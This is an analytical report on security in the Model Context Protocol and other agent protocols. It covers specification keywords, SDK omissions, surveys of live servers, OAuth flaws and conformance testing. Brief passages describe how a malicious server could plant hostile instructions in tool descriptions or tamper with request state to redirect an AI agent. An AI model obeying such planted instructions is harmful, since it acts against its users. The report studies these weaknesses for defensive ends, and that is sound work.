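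Official backing doesn't always get a protocol adopted. In the 1980s ISO and its partners developed OSI, a rival set of network protocols, with support from the European Community and large manufacturers such as IBM, but the internet's protocols already had the users. Bucknall and colleagues report that by the early 1990s many of the committees working on OSI were coordinating by email over the network OSI was supposed to replace. Mandates to use OSI faded in the United States and Europe.

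People may also compare the price of a secure version with that of the insecure one they already have. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that someone used to the cheaper, insecure version may refuse to pay extra for security, even if they would have paid the full price for the secure version had it been the only one. If so, the default matters even before anyone looks at the settings, because it determines what people see as an extra.

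### Whether waiting makes security more expensive

Bucknall and colleagues apply this history to agent protocols. They argue that the internet's designers gave security a low priority because its early users were a small group of researchers who trusted each other. In 1988 a self-replicating program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, disabled more than 6,000 computers, which showed that trust was no longer enough. By the time secure protocols were ready, the insecure ones had millions of users, and each new user made it harder to switch everyone over. MCP depends on the same network effects and has grown far faster. Its 70,000 potential servers appeared within about 15 months, while the internet took roughly two decades to connect a similar number of computers. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that if MCP's designers put off security now, adding it will become steadily harder.

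MCP's first authorization rules, in March 2025, relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an unfamiliar client register itself with a server. Supporting it was too much work for many server developers, and in November 2025 the maintainers moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback for existing products.

The other sign comes from an April 2026 report by the security company OX Security, which said that MCP's official SDKs don't check the command that starts a server on the user's own computer before passing it to the operating system. One proposed fix would have limited clients to starting verified servers, but it would also have broken the way every existing local server starts. Anthropic answered that MCP's design relies on the configuration being trustworthy, and that application developers are responsible for safeguards.

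Bucknall and colleagues write that they "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP", only that the conditions for one are present, and they call for studies of the servers in use. A MUST can't help with weaknesses that have no robust technical solution yet, and they say these include AI agents' susceptibility to malicious instructions in a tool's description.

Some of the argument's own evidence counts against it. HTTPS became cheaper for each website as the web grew, because Let's Encrypt could spread the cost of its tools over millions of sites. Although there were more sites to move in 2016 than in 2000, each was much easier to move. A few browser makers could also put pressure on nearly every site at once. MCP's SDKs may offer a similar way to influence many developers, since a new default there would reach most of them at their next update. But servers whose owners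 never update would stay as they are, and these may well be the worst protected.

MCP's designers replaced the registration method after eight months, which shows that requiring a method too early also carries a risk. If they had made authorization mandatory with that method in March 2025, many more servers would have had to build something the designers soon abandoned. This is a reason to settle on a sound method before requiring it, but a protocol could still require some form of access check early.

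### Whether the wording made the difference

In the histories so far, protections spread slowly while they were optional. This doesn't show that the word OPTIONAL was the cause, and the few studies that connect the wording of specifications to what people deployed are inconclusive.

McQuistin and colleagues found that, among their 155 RFCs, those with more requirement keywords per page were somewhat more likely to be widely deployed (a coefficient of 0.34, with p = 0.083). They suggest that well-specified requirements lead to products that work together reliably. The evidence for this link is weak because they tested 48 variables and treated any p-value of 0.1 or less as significant, so about five would be expected to pass by chance. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if people write more careful specifications for protocols they expect to succeed. And the count pools all the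 keywords, so an RFC with forty MAYs scores the same as one of equal length with forty MUSTs, and we can't learn from it whether requiring a feature gets it used.

Rautenstrauch and Stock studied whether websites follow rules that are not optional. They drew 106 rules from HTTP and related specifications that a tester could check from a server's replies: 41 requirements, 27 recommendations and 38 rules about the exact format of messages. They sent about six million requests to 9,990 websites, half of them very popular and half fairly obscure. Of the 9,468 sites they could reach, 99.6% broke at least one rule. Sites broke 4.69 rules on average, and the average was the same for popular and obscure sites.

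They also tested nine widely used server programs on their own machines, mostly with default settings. Each program broke between six and ten rules. All nine broke the same MUST, which requires a server to reject any request that names two websites or no valid one. Seven also failed to reject requests containing certain forbidden characters, which attackers can use to make two machines read the same message differently.

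The rule that live sites broke most often was a SHOULD. When a browser signals that it prefers encryption, a site that is ready for permanent HTTPS should reply with an instruction to use HTTPS from then on. Rautenstrauch and Stock found that 8,440 sites (89%) failed to do this at least once. The true number of violations is probably lower, because the rule applies only to sites that are ready. Only 2,386 of the 8,440 were certainly ready, since they sent the instruction in reply to other requests.

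The study was not designed to test whether SHOULDs are followed less often than MUSTs. The researchers left out every MAY, and they tested several of the MUSTs only on their own machines because, for safety, they did not send malformed requests to other people's websites. The study does show that makers and operators often break requirements, so the right baseline for an optional feature is actual compliance with MUSTs, not full compliance. The 5G networks that lacked compulsory protections also support using that baseline.

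Rautenstrauch and Stock put much of the blame on an old internet maxim, "be liberal in what you accept from others". Browsers and servers quietly repair or ignore faulty messages, so the sender never finds out. For example, 550 sites used an unencrypted connection to send the instruction to use HTTPS. Browsers disregard the instruction when it arrives that way, but the sites' owners may well believe that it protects them. A faulty QUIC set-up, by contrast, tends to fail at once, because the two sides cannot connect without working keys. Sometimes the specification is also at fault. A later analysis of HTTP/1.1, published by the Internet Society, found that the duties of clients and servers were clear but those of proxies, the machines that pass messages between them, were ambiguous.

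A more basic problem with comparing optional and mandatory features is that committees don't assign the keywords at random. They tend to write MUST for features that are easy to implement or that most makers already include, and MAY for those that are hard to implement or contested. HTTP/2 encryption was optional because people objected to requiring it. If the harder features end up optional, they will be used less than the mandatory ones even if the keyword has no effect.

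The cases are also a biased sample, because papers about slow adoption cover protocols that were adopted slowly, such as HTTPS, DNSSEC and RPKI. They seldom mention SSH, which spread widely for remote logins without a rule that every machine must have it. A fair sample would include every optional protection that the IETF standardised in a given period, even those now forgotten, and track the adoption of each.

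An even better test would be a feature whose keyword changed while its users and the effort and money it required stayed the same. IPsec in IPv6 comes fairly close. Its keyword changed from MUST to SHOULD in 2011, but without reliable counts from before and after, the effect of that change can't be determined.

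## Required and optional controls in agent protocols and in running servers

Researchers have counted the requirement keywords in MCP's specification, checked the official SDKs against those requirements, and surveyed thousands of live servers. We can therefore trace a control from the specification to the SDKs, which most developers use, and then to live servers.

### How much of MCP is mandatory

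*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) identifies 275 clauses in MCP's June 2025 revision and sorts them by how binding they are.

| Kind of clause | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MUST without a condition | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST with a condition | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and the rest | 138 | 50.2% |

The paper treats only the 59 unconditional MUSTs as mandatory and concludes that 78.5% of the clauses are optional. If conditional MUSTs counted as mandatory too, about half would be optional.

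They count conditional MUSTs as optional because a developer can avoid the condition. This is true of a rule about HTTP, which a server running on the user's own computer may never use. But hardly any server can avoid the rule that a server with tools MUST declare them, because a server without tools would be of little use to most agents. Developers also don't control some of the conditions. For example, a server that checks tokens MUST reject an expired one, and its developer can't stop clients from sending one. How much of MCP is optional therefore depends on the product. Many of the 78 conditional MUSTs probably apply to a remote server that checks tokens, and far fewer apply to a small local one.

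Yang and colleagues illustrate conditional MUSTs with the clause "When using the HTTP transport, servers MUST implement OAuth 2.0". (OAuth is the usual way for a web user to give one application limited access to an account held elsewhere.) The authorization page of that revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), has no such rule. Authorization is OPTIONAL, and products that support it over HTTP SHOULD follow the page. The page does require servers to implement one particular OAuth document, which may explain the misquotation. Yang and colleagues also date the revision to 8 June 2025 in one place and to 18 June, the correct date, in another. Their other main examples on tools and tokens match the published wording. Still, someone else sorting the same clauses could easily get somewhat different totals.

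### Authorization from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, Model Context Protocol said authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", though the maintainers were considering ways to add them. The first rules followed in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Every later revision has kept the sentence that makes authorization OPTIONAL, but the maintainers have added rules for those who adopt it. The table lists the main additions. Those of November 2025 come from Model Context Protocol, and those of July 2026 come from Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*.

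| Revision | Authorization | Main new rules for those who adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Not covered | None |
| March 2025 | OPTIONAL | Products MUST use OAuth 2.1, and clients MUST use PKCE, which stops a thief from using an intercepted approval code |
| June 2025 | OPTIONAL | Servers MUST check that a token is meant for them, and MUST NOT pass it on to other services |
| November 2025 | OPTIONAL | Clients MUST refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't support PKCE |
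| July 2026 | OPTIONAL | Clients MUST check the authorization server's identifier if they receive one, and MUST NOT reuse credentials from one authorization server with another |

Dynamic Client Registration went from a SHOULD in the March and June 2025 revisions to a MAY in the November revision. The July 2026 revision deprecated it, so new products should not adopt it.

The March 2025 revision of MCP makes authorization OPTIONAL, and HTTP implementations that support it SHOULD follow the revision's authorization rules. One of those rules is "MCP auth implementations MUST implement OAuth 2.1", but it applies only to implementations that follow the rules in the first place. A server that asks callers for a fixed password-like key instead of an OAuth token therefore departs from a recommendation, not a requirement. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote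 MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth 2.1 as the mandatory framework for authentication over HTTP under this revision, which is an understandable reading given the word MUST.

The MCP specification does include security requirements. Its token rules bind everyone who adopts authorization, and other security rules apply whether or not they adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers MUST validate the inputs to their tools, limit how often clients can call them and "implement proper access controls". Mohiuddin therefore goes too far in writing that the specification "does not include normative security requirements". The claim appears in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF.

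The last of these makes it harder to say whether an open server conforms. Open access may be proper for a server that offers weather forecasts, but it is hard to see how it could be for one that offers a company's customer records. An open server of the second kind arguably breaks this MUST, even though the authorization page lets it go without authorization. A tester would have trouble enforcing the rule, because they would need to know which data are sensitive and the page doesn't define "proper". ISO and IEC would probably not accept the wording, since they require "shall" provisions to be objectively verifiable.

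There is a good reason not to require OAuth for all MCP servers. When a client starts a server on the user's own computer, nobody else on the network can reach the connection between them. Under MCP, such servers SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth rules and should take their credentials from the computer's environment instead. This reason doesn't apply to remote servers, and the maintainers could have made authorization a MUST for those.

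### Human approval, consent and tool annotations

Under MCP's current text on tools, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Despite the word "always", SHOULD allows exceptions. Applications SHOULD show the user which tools the AI model can reach and ask for confirmation "for operations". Further down, the page narrows the confirmation requests to "sensitive operations" but doesn't define them. Before sending data to a server, clients SHOULD also show it to the user, so that private data isn't sent unnoticed.

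The wording on consent is stricter in plain English. In the draft of the July 2026 revision, the opening page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". A host is the AI application that contains the client. This "must" is in lower case, so it lacks the defined force of a requirement. A few lines later the maintainers concede that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and use a capitalised SHOULD for building consent into applications. It is unclear from either passage whether a user may consent once to all future calls, which would let an agent keep calling tools without interrupting the user to ask again.

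MCP's use of SHOULD for human approval is understandable, because an agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask, and a server receives the same request whether the user clicked "allow" or the client sent it automatically. But people can't infer from a product's claim to follow MCP that a human approved anything.

Tool annotations could help clients decide when to ask the user. A server uses these labels to describe what a tool does, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. The maintainers added them in March 2025, at the same time as OAuth, according to the changelog in Model Context Protocol (2025). Servers can omit annotations. Clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted, because a malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

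It is unclear how many servers supply annotations. The two surveys of live servers discussed below were designed to measure authentication and vulnerabilities. Some server directories require annotations, but that doesn't show how common they are among servers in general.

### Signed agent cards in A2A

A digital signature on an A2A agent card lets a client detect changes to the card and, if the client already trusts the signing key, confirm who published it. Under the A2A specification, publishers MAY sign their cards, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card.

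Because signing agent cards is optional, a client that requires signatures will turn away agents whose publishers chose not to sign. If the client accepts unsigned cards instead, an attacker who alters a card can remove its signature. A company can avoid the problem with business partners by agreeing in advance that all their cards will be signed, but it can't do this with an agent it has never dealt with before. Even a valid signature shows only who made the claims in a card, not whether the agent behaves as described.

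### The designers' reason for leaving controls optional

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is meant to serve very different products. Its *Base Protocol* (2024) states that every product MUST support the basic message format and the steps that open and close a connection. Products MAY support other components "based on the specific needs of the application".

Yang and colleagues explain this with two agents. One uses tools that change while it runs, so it needs messages about the changes. The other uses a fixed set of tools, so a MUST for everyone would force its developers to build something they don't need.

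The diversity of agents is a good argument for making requirements conditional, but a weaker one for using SHOULD. A rule that servers MUST report changes if their tools change would put no burden on an agent with fixed tools. The existing clause is already conditional, since it covers only servers that have announced that they report changes. The diversity of agents doesn't explain why these servers are then allowed not to report them.

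The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol do sometimes strengthen keywords. Their June 2025 changelog records a change from SHOULD to MUST in the rules on a connection's life cycle. Yang and colleagues want them to do the same for a small baseline of clauses that matter most for security.

### What ten SDKs left out

If an SDK leaves out a clause, thousands of products built with it can lack that clause too. MCP had ten official SDKs, each for a different programming language, and Yang and colleagues checked each one against all 275 clauses.

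They built an analyser for these 2,750 checks. It first converts each SDK into a common format that lists its functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. For each clause, a language model then searches the list for related functions, reads only those parts of the code and judges whether the SDK does what the clause describes. If its confidence is too low, it tries new search terms, and as a last resort it searches the entire code. The checks cost $542, or about 20 cents each.

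For example, in the TypeScript SDK, the function that updates a tool also sends the tool-change notification, so the analyser passed it. The Python SDK had a function for sending the notification, but the function that adds a tool never called it, so the analyser recorded an omission. Developers using the Python SDK could still send the notification, but they had to call the notification function themselves.

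Yang and colleagues present the missing notification as a security gap because tool descriptions go to the AI model, and a server could add malicious instructions to a harmless description without the client knowing. The danger is real, but the notification is a poor defence against it. Anyone who runs a malicious server can suppress the message whatever the SDK does, and changing the requirement from SHOULD to MUST would not stop them. A client is better protected if it compares the current descriptions with those its user approved. The notification is mainly useful with honest servers, and since July 2026 they send it only to clients that have asked for it.

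The analyser found 1,270 omissions across the ten SDKs.

| SDK | Unconditional MUSTs omitted (of 59) | Other clauses omitted (of 216) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 17 (29%) | 76 (35%) |
| Go | 18 (31%) | 62 (29%) |
| TypeScript | 20 (34%) | 62 (29%) |
| C# | 22 (37%) | 76 (35%) |
| Java | 24 (41%) | 82 (38%) |
| Rust | 26 (44%) | 90 (42%) |
| Ruby | 35 (59%) | 132 (61%) |
| Swift | 35 (59%) | 135 (63%) |
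| Kotlin | 36 (61%) | 111 (51%) |
| PHP | 42 (71%) | 169 (78%) |
| All ten | 275 of 590 (47%) | 995 of 2,160 (46%) |

Most of the omitted clauses are ones that Yang and colleagues class as optional, and they conclude that SDK developers tend to follow the mandatory rules and skip the optional ones. But by their count nearly four fifths of all clauses are optional, so most omissions would be optional even if developers ignored the keywords. It is fairer to compare the percentage of clauses omitted in each class, and the two percentages are almost the same. On these figures, which SDK a developer picks matters far more than whether a clause has an unconditional MUST.

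Keywords may still make a difference despite this result. The MUSTs may be harder to implement than the other clauses, and some probably bind parties whose code isn't in an SDK, such as the operators of authorization servers. The column of other clauses also mixes conditional MUSTs with SHOULDs and MAYs. An SDK can leave out a MAY and still comply, so some of the 995 omissions are not violations. The published totals contain small errors, including two different figures for PHP, but they are too small to change the comparison. Even MCP's official code does not always do what a MUST requires. This agrees with Rautenstrauch and Stock's study of websites, in which nearly every site broke at least one rule.

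For each SDK, human reviewers checked 20 omissions the analyser had reported and 20 clauses it had passed. Its precision (the share of reported omissions that were real) was 86%, and its recall (the share of real omissions that it caught) was 87%. Precision was lowest for the Python SDK, where seven of the 20 reported omissions were false alarms. At the overall error rates, about 1,090 of the 1,270 reported omissions are real and the analyser missed about 200 others, so the total is roughly right even though about one in seven of the individual findings is wrong.

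The paper's other headline figure, 1,265 "potential risks", is less informative. It counts the omissions that a language model flagged as letting an attacker control the content or timing of a message. The model flagged all but five, or more than 99%, so the figure doesn't help identify which omissions are dangerous. One of the paper's examples is a missing setting for how often the two sides send "ping" messages to check the connection. The Python SDK's maintainers gave it a low priority, and MCP's July 2026 revision has since removed ping.

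Yang and colleagues reported 26 problems to the maintainers, who acknowledged 20.

| Reports went to | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's private security channel | 3 | All confirmed |
| Python SDK | 20 | 15 marked "ready for work", 5 marked as duplicates of planned work on conformance testing |
| Go SDK | 2 | 1 confirmed |
| TypeScript SDK | 1 | Confirmed |

Five of the Python reports received high priority. In one of them, the client checked that it had an unexpired token but not that the token came from the right authorization server, so it could send one server's token to another. The specification already prohibited this with a MUST NOT. The security team replied about the tool-change notification: "We agree that servers should declare this as a best practice". The notification clause was still a SHOULD in July 2026.

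The acceptance rate shows that many findings were worth fixing, but not that attackers could exploit them. In the public reports, Yang and colleagues withheld the attack details and described each problem as a missing feature. Most reports also concerned a single SDK. The maintainers' most useful response was probably their request for runnable tests to add to MCP's planned test suite, since a test can catch the same omission in every later release.

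### What live servers ask of callers

A server's protections may differ from those in the SDK it was built with, because the developer can write protections the SDK lacks or leave off those it provides.

Zhou and colleagues searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 answered as live servers. In a random check of 100 of these, 99 were real MCP servers. They then recorded what each server required of its callers.

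| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Almost six in ten servers had some kind of access check, although the authorization page has never required one. It is therefore too strong to say that people leave optional access checks unused. The claim fits OAuth better, since fewer than a third of servers used it, but OAuth had been part of MCP for only about a year.

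Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers without a check and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. They don't give the size of the selection, so we can't estimate how many of the 3,233 held something worth protecting. At least one did. A company had meant it for internal use and mistakenly left out authentication, a situation Schiller warned of in 2002, and anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

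In a later audit, *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources for MCP servers in July 2026, including software registries and certificate records, and tested 414 of the 640 he confirmed. Of these, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This figure includes servers that require an API key instead of OAuth, while the 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues does not, so the gap between the two isn't evidence that security collapsed within months. Both sources contain enough detail to compare them on the same measure.

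| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No check of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (41%) | 106 of 464 (23%), in one scan |
| No OAuth, with or without another check | 5,545 of 7,973 (70%) | 380 of 414 (92%) |

Padilla found a smaller share of completely open servers than Zhou and colleagues did, and a larger share without OAuth. The way he chose servers explains at least part of the second difference. He excluded from the tests any server that responded to the opening message with an authentication error. A server that follows MCP's authorization rules should respond that way to a caller without a token, so the audit probably left out many servers that used OAuth properly.

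Neither sample represents all MCP servers. Padilla cites an estimate of more than 21,000 publicly reachable endpoints in May 2026, and such scans miss servers inside company networks. The population also changes quickly, and 193 of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review, though short-lived demonstrations would produce the same pattern. Both surveys predate the revision of 28 July 2026, so they can't measure the effect of its new rules.

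### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether OAuth was implemented correctly on the servers that used it. They recorded the messages of the login process, checked them for known weaknesses and, where necessary, sent test requests. The weaknesses fall into nine types, such as mistakes in how a server registers unfamiliar clients or ensures that an approval goes back to the client that requested it.

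All 119 tested servers had at least one flaw, for a total of 325. Flaws in Dynamic Client Registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account, and the disclosures led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The 119 servers are only about 5% of the 2,428 that used OAuth. The researchers wanted a process they could largely automate, so they kept the 1,118 servers that advertised Dynamic Client Registration. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to require no authentication, 573 that they could not test and 7 that behaved abnormally. The untestable servers included 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well have been better protected than the rest. Because every server in the final group offered Dynamic Client Registration, the 96.6% figure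 doesn't measure how common registration flaws are among OAuth servers in general.

Even so, finding flaws in all 119 servers is a poor result, and it is awkward for the MCP specification, which recommended Dynamic Client Registration until November 2025. Developers who followed that SHOULD took on the feature in which Zhou and colleagues later found the most widespread flaws. Those who registered clients by hand avoided that risk but had to do more work for every new client.

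### Controls left out, ignored or built wrongly

A server can lack a working control because the specification made it optional, because the developer ignored a requirement, or because the developer implemented it incorrectly. A stronger keyword can directly change only the first of these, so a combined count of insecure servers from these findings does not by itself justify more MUSTs.

Most open servers took the first route. Leaving out authorization may be sensible for a demonstration with public data, where a MUST would add work without protecting much. The company with the exposed customer records seems never to have made a choice. A server that refused unknown callers by default would probably have helped it more than a sentence in the specification. Even a demonstration can be harmful. Padilla counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine and had no access controls,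 and a stranger could misuse such a machine even if it held no private data.

The Python client violated a requirement by not checking where its tokens came from. The specification already stated this requirement in its strongest terms, so the maintainers could not fix the problem by changing the keyword. Someone had to notice the omission, and in this case researchers found it with an analyser.

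The 119 OAuth servers had implemented the optional control incorrectly. If MCP had required OAuth of all remote servers in 2025, more developers would have built it, and presumably many would have made the same mistakes. A flawed login may still be better than none, because it can stop a stranger who simply connects, but it may also make the owner overconfident in the server's security. Padilla also found that some servers used fixed tokens that were empty or easy to guess, which is hardly better than having no check.

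These failures can be hard to tell apart from outside. The 32 servers that Zhou and colleagues removed from their tests advertised OAuth but let callers in without it. Their owners may have switched the check off deliberately or may believe it is working.

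## What a conformance test can and cannot observe

An outside tester sees only the messages that a product sends and how it reacts to the messages it receives. A requirement is *observable* if such a tester can detect a breach of it. Contributors propose changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). One of these, SEP-2484, sets a rule for testing new features and counts behaviour as observable if it shows up in the messages or in side effects of the connection, such as status codes and redirects. For a server on the user's own computer, the program's printed output and exit code also count.

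Whether a requirement says MUST, SHOULD or MAY is a poor guide to whether a test can observe it. The examples below come from the July 2026 changelog of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and from mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a test report for an independent MCP implementation.

| | A tester can detect a breach | A tester cannot |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | Servers MUST answer a request for the protocol versions they support | Clients MUST keep refresh tokens confidential in storage |
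| SHOULD | Servers SHOULD identify themselves in every result | Clients SHOULD show a meaningful error after a failed registration |

A refresh token is a long-lived credential that a client uses to obtain new access tokens. A client that saves it in a file every program on the computer can read breaks a MUST, but a test that examines only messages can't detect this, because the messages look exactly like those of a client that stores the token securely. A server that leaves its name out of its results breaks only a SHOULD, but a test can detect the omission from one reply.

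### Declaring the options before the test

Testers faced the same difficulty with OSI, the family of network protocols that lost out to the internet protocols. OSI specifications had many options, so a laboratory first had to find out which ones a product implemented. ITU (1995) sets out the method, which ISO and IEC also published as ISO/IEC 9646-1. ITU still lists its version as in force.

The supplier first fills in a questionnaire, called a protocol implementation conformance statement, about which mandatory, conditional and optional capabilities the product has. A second form covers practical matters, such as the product's address and which of the claimed capabilities are untestable. Before running any tests, the laboratory compares the questionnaire with the specification to find faults, such as a declared feature that requires an undeclared one.

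Next, the laboratory uses the answers to select its tests. It may start with a few quick ones to see whether the product can connect. Capability tests check that the declared features are present, and behaviour tests examine how the product responds to correct and faulty messages. The result of each test is pass, fail or inconclusive.

A laboratory that used this method on an MCP server would ask the supplier whether the server supports authorization. If the supplier answered no, the laboratory would skip the token tests, and the server could still pass. If the supplier answered yes, the laboratory would send an expired token and fail the server if it accepted the token. A buyer who saw the questionnaire along with the result would know whether the server supported authorization. Under the ITU text, the supplier's reasons for leaving out an option, such as a target price, do not affect conformance.

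According to the ITU, exhaustive testing is impractical for most protocols, and a test "detects errors rather than their absence". The tests don't cover performance, robustness or reliability. Two conforming products may still fail to work together, so the ITU recommends also testing them with each other. Its text doesn't cover certification.

OSI specifications describe some of a product's internal behaviour, but real products have to meet only the requirements on external behaviour. MCP, by contrast, has many MUSTs about internal behaviour, such as how a client stores its credentials, and these are binding even though no test of messages can enforce them.

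### How SEP-2484 links requirements to tests

Before SEP-2484, each SDK's developers worked from the English text and hoped they had read it as others did. Tests came later, if at all, and sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs disagreed. The maintainers proposed SEP-2484 in March 2026, and the Model Context Protocol index now lists it as final.

The rule applies after the maintainers accept a proposal and before they declare it final. If the proposal changes observable behaviour, the sponsor who guides it through the process has to make sure someone writes a test scenario. The scenario goes into a shared test suite and has to pass against a working example of the feature.

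A file accompanies the scenario, with a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, but a MAY needs no row. Each row either names the check that covers the requirement or explains why there is none. If a product fails a check, the suite reports a failure for a MUST but only a warning for a SHOULD.

A requirement can be excluded on two accepted grounds. If the behaviour is observable but the test software can't handle it yet, the row should link to an open task to fix that. If the behaviour is not observable, a stated reason is enough. A proposal whose requirements are all unobservable needs no test.

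Under SEP-2484, a MAY gets no row, which is reasonable because a product can't fail to do something optional. But RFC 2119 also requires products with an option and products without it to work together, and that requirement gets no row unless the proposal states it with a MUST or SHOULD.

The sponsor decides what counts as a requirement and checks that the file is complete, but doesn't review the test code. "Not observable" is the easier exclusion to write because it creates no further work, so the maintainers advise sponsors to push back if a file has suspiciously many exclusions. When a test conflicts with the specification, the specification prevails and the conflict is treated as a bug in the test. Developers can dispute a test, which then stops affecting SDK ratings until the maintainers resolve the dispute.

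The rule isn't retroactive. Contributors may add tests for older parts of MCP, but the maintainers don't require them to account for every older MUST.

### What the coverage figures contain

In June 2026, mcpkit listed 159 requirements from 12 proposals. Of these, 79 had a check, 78 were excluded, and 2 had neither a check nor an exclusion. These figures measure the official suite's coverage of the proposals, not mcpkit's performance.

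The exclusions have quite different causes, so they don't show that half of the new requirements are untestable. Here are the exclusions, sorted by the reason given in each row.

| Why the suite has no check | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not observable | 45 | Clients that poll a server MUST space out their requests |
| Obsolete | 18 | Rules for Tasks, a feature that has moved out of MCP's core |
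| Not yet built, or outside the suite's reach | 12 | Six rules for connections between a client and a server on the same computer |
| Duplicate of another requirement | 3 | Products MUST continue to validate inputs |

Removing the obsolete and duplicate rows leaves 138 requirements. The suite checks 57% of them, classifies 33% as unobservable, and could in principle add checks for the other 10%. Of the 45 unobservable requirements, 23 contain a MUST or MUST NOT and 22 contain only a SHOULD or SHOULD NOT, so the stronger keyword did not make these requirements testable.

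The sorting involves some judgement, and a few of the 45 rows are unobservable only because the tester lacks information. One proposal recommends different settings for web applications and for programs installed on a computer. The suite can detect which setting a client uses, but not which kind of client it is. Under the OSI method, the supplier would have declared the kind of client. Another row covers a MUST about access controls on a server's tools and data. The suite excludes this requirement as "implementation guidance", but a tester with two accounts and a list of what each may see could check much of it.

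One of the gaps concerns the control this report began with, a server's refusal of a token meant for another server. MCP requires this refusal with a MUST, and it is easy to observe. But according to a note in the list, the official server suite did not yet test servers that require authorization, so in June 2026 a server could pass the entire suite without ever being sent a wrong token. The official tests did cover the client's side of authorization, including three checks on whether a client reuses one authorization server's credentials with another.

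Such counts can also change for clerical reasons. In May 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) recorded 12 requirements as newly tested because the names of existing checks now matched those in the list.

### A MUST that the suite excludes as internal

SEP-2322 shows how a test can cover part of a security requirement and miss the rest. Since July 2026, MCP servers no longer have to keep a record of earlier requests. If a server needs user input partway through a task, it sends its questions to the client and can attach a block of data, `requestState`, that records its progress. The client collects the answers and repeats the original request with the answers and the block attached.

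Because the block passes through the client, a malicious client could alter it, for instance by changing the name of the file the user had agreed to delete. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore says that servers must treat the block as if an attacker controlled it and must protect its integrity. A server can protect the block by attaching a code computed from the data and a secret key. If anyone changes the data, the code no longer matches. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the redesign as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

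The coverage list excludes this MUST because the choice of method is internal to the server. But the same proposal includes a check called "reject-tampered-state". A tester can alter the block, send it back and see whether the server refuses it, which would expose a server with no protection.

But a server could also use a simple checksum that involves no secret. Such a server would detect a crude alteration and probably pass the check. An attacker who knew the method could still change the data, compute a new checksum and get the block accepted. A tester could discover this weakness only by guessing the method or by reading the code, as Yang and colleagues' analyser did with the SDKs.

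The list nevertheless gives SEP-2322 the status "pass". This means that every requirement either has a check or is excluded, but a hurried reader could think someone has tested the integrity protection.

### A requirement that no longer needed a test

SEP-2260 has twelve exclusions and no checks, but this is less of a problem than it looks. MCP servers could once send requests to a client, for example to ask the user for information. Earlier revisions specified that these requests SHOULD relate to something the client had asked for. SEP-2260 made this a MUST, so that servers could no longer contact the user unprompted.

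SEP-2322 then removed the mechanism. A server now puts its questions in its reply to the client, so they always belong to a request. This made ten of the twelve rules unnecessary, so the list excludes them. Designing a protocol so that a rule can't be broken may be the best way to enforce it in agent protocols, as with QUIC, where nobody has to check that the connection is encrypted.

A badly written server could still send the old kind of request. A different proposal, SEP-2575, has a check whose name suggests it looks for this. Even after the redesign, one of the two remaining rows requires messages to "relate to" the client's request, and a test program can't judge whether a question about the user's home address relates to a request for the weather.

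### The SDK tiers

In *SDKs Tiering System*, Harper and Weinberger (2025) proposed ranking MCP's SDKs in three tiers, partly by their test results. Tier 1 requires a score of 100%, Tier 2 requires 80%, and Tier 3 has no minimum. The tiers also reflect maintenance. For example, the developers of a Tier 1 SDK have to fix critical bugs within seven days.

Model Context Protocol's current rules require a Tier 1 SDK to include every non-experimental feature, even those the protocol makes optional. The tier works rather like a profile, because it turns a MAY for developers in general into a requirement for top-ranked SDKs.

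The score leaves out several kinds of test:

- tests for versions of MCP that the SDK doesn't target
- pending or skipped tests
- tests for experimental features
- tests for compatibility with old versions, unless the SDK claims it
- disputed tests

Most of these exclusions are sensible. In one of its additional test runs, mcpkit passed 25 tests and failed one, and it attributes the failure to a mistake in the test. But an SDK could presumably ignore every recommendation and still score 100%, because a failed SHOULD produces only a warning. The 80% threshold also appears to give all tests equal weight, so a Tier 2 SDK could fail every security test if those tests made up less than a fifth of the total.

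The SDK's maintainers run the tests and apply for a tier, and a working group of the MCP project decides. The group may demote a Tier 1 SDK if any test fails continuously for four weeks, or a Tier 2 SDK if more than 20% of tests do. In the original design, the test program calls tools on an example server built with the SDK, such as one that returns a greeting. A developer who builds a product with a Tier 1 SDK can switch off the product's access check without changing the SDK's score.

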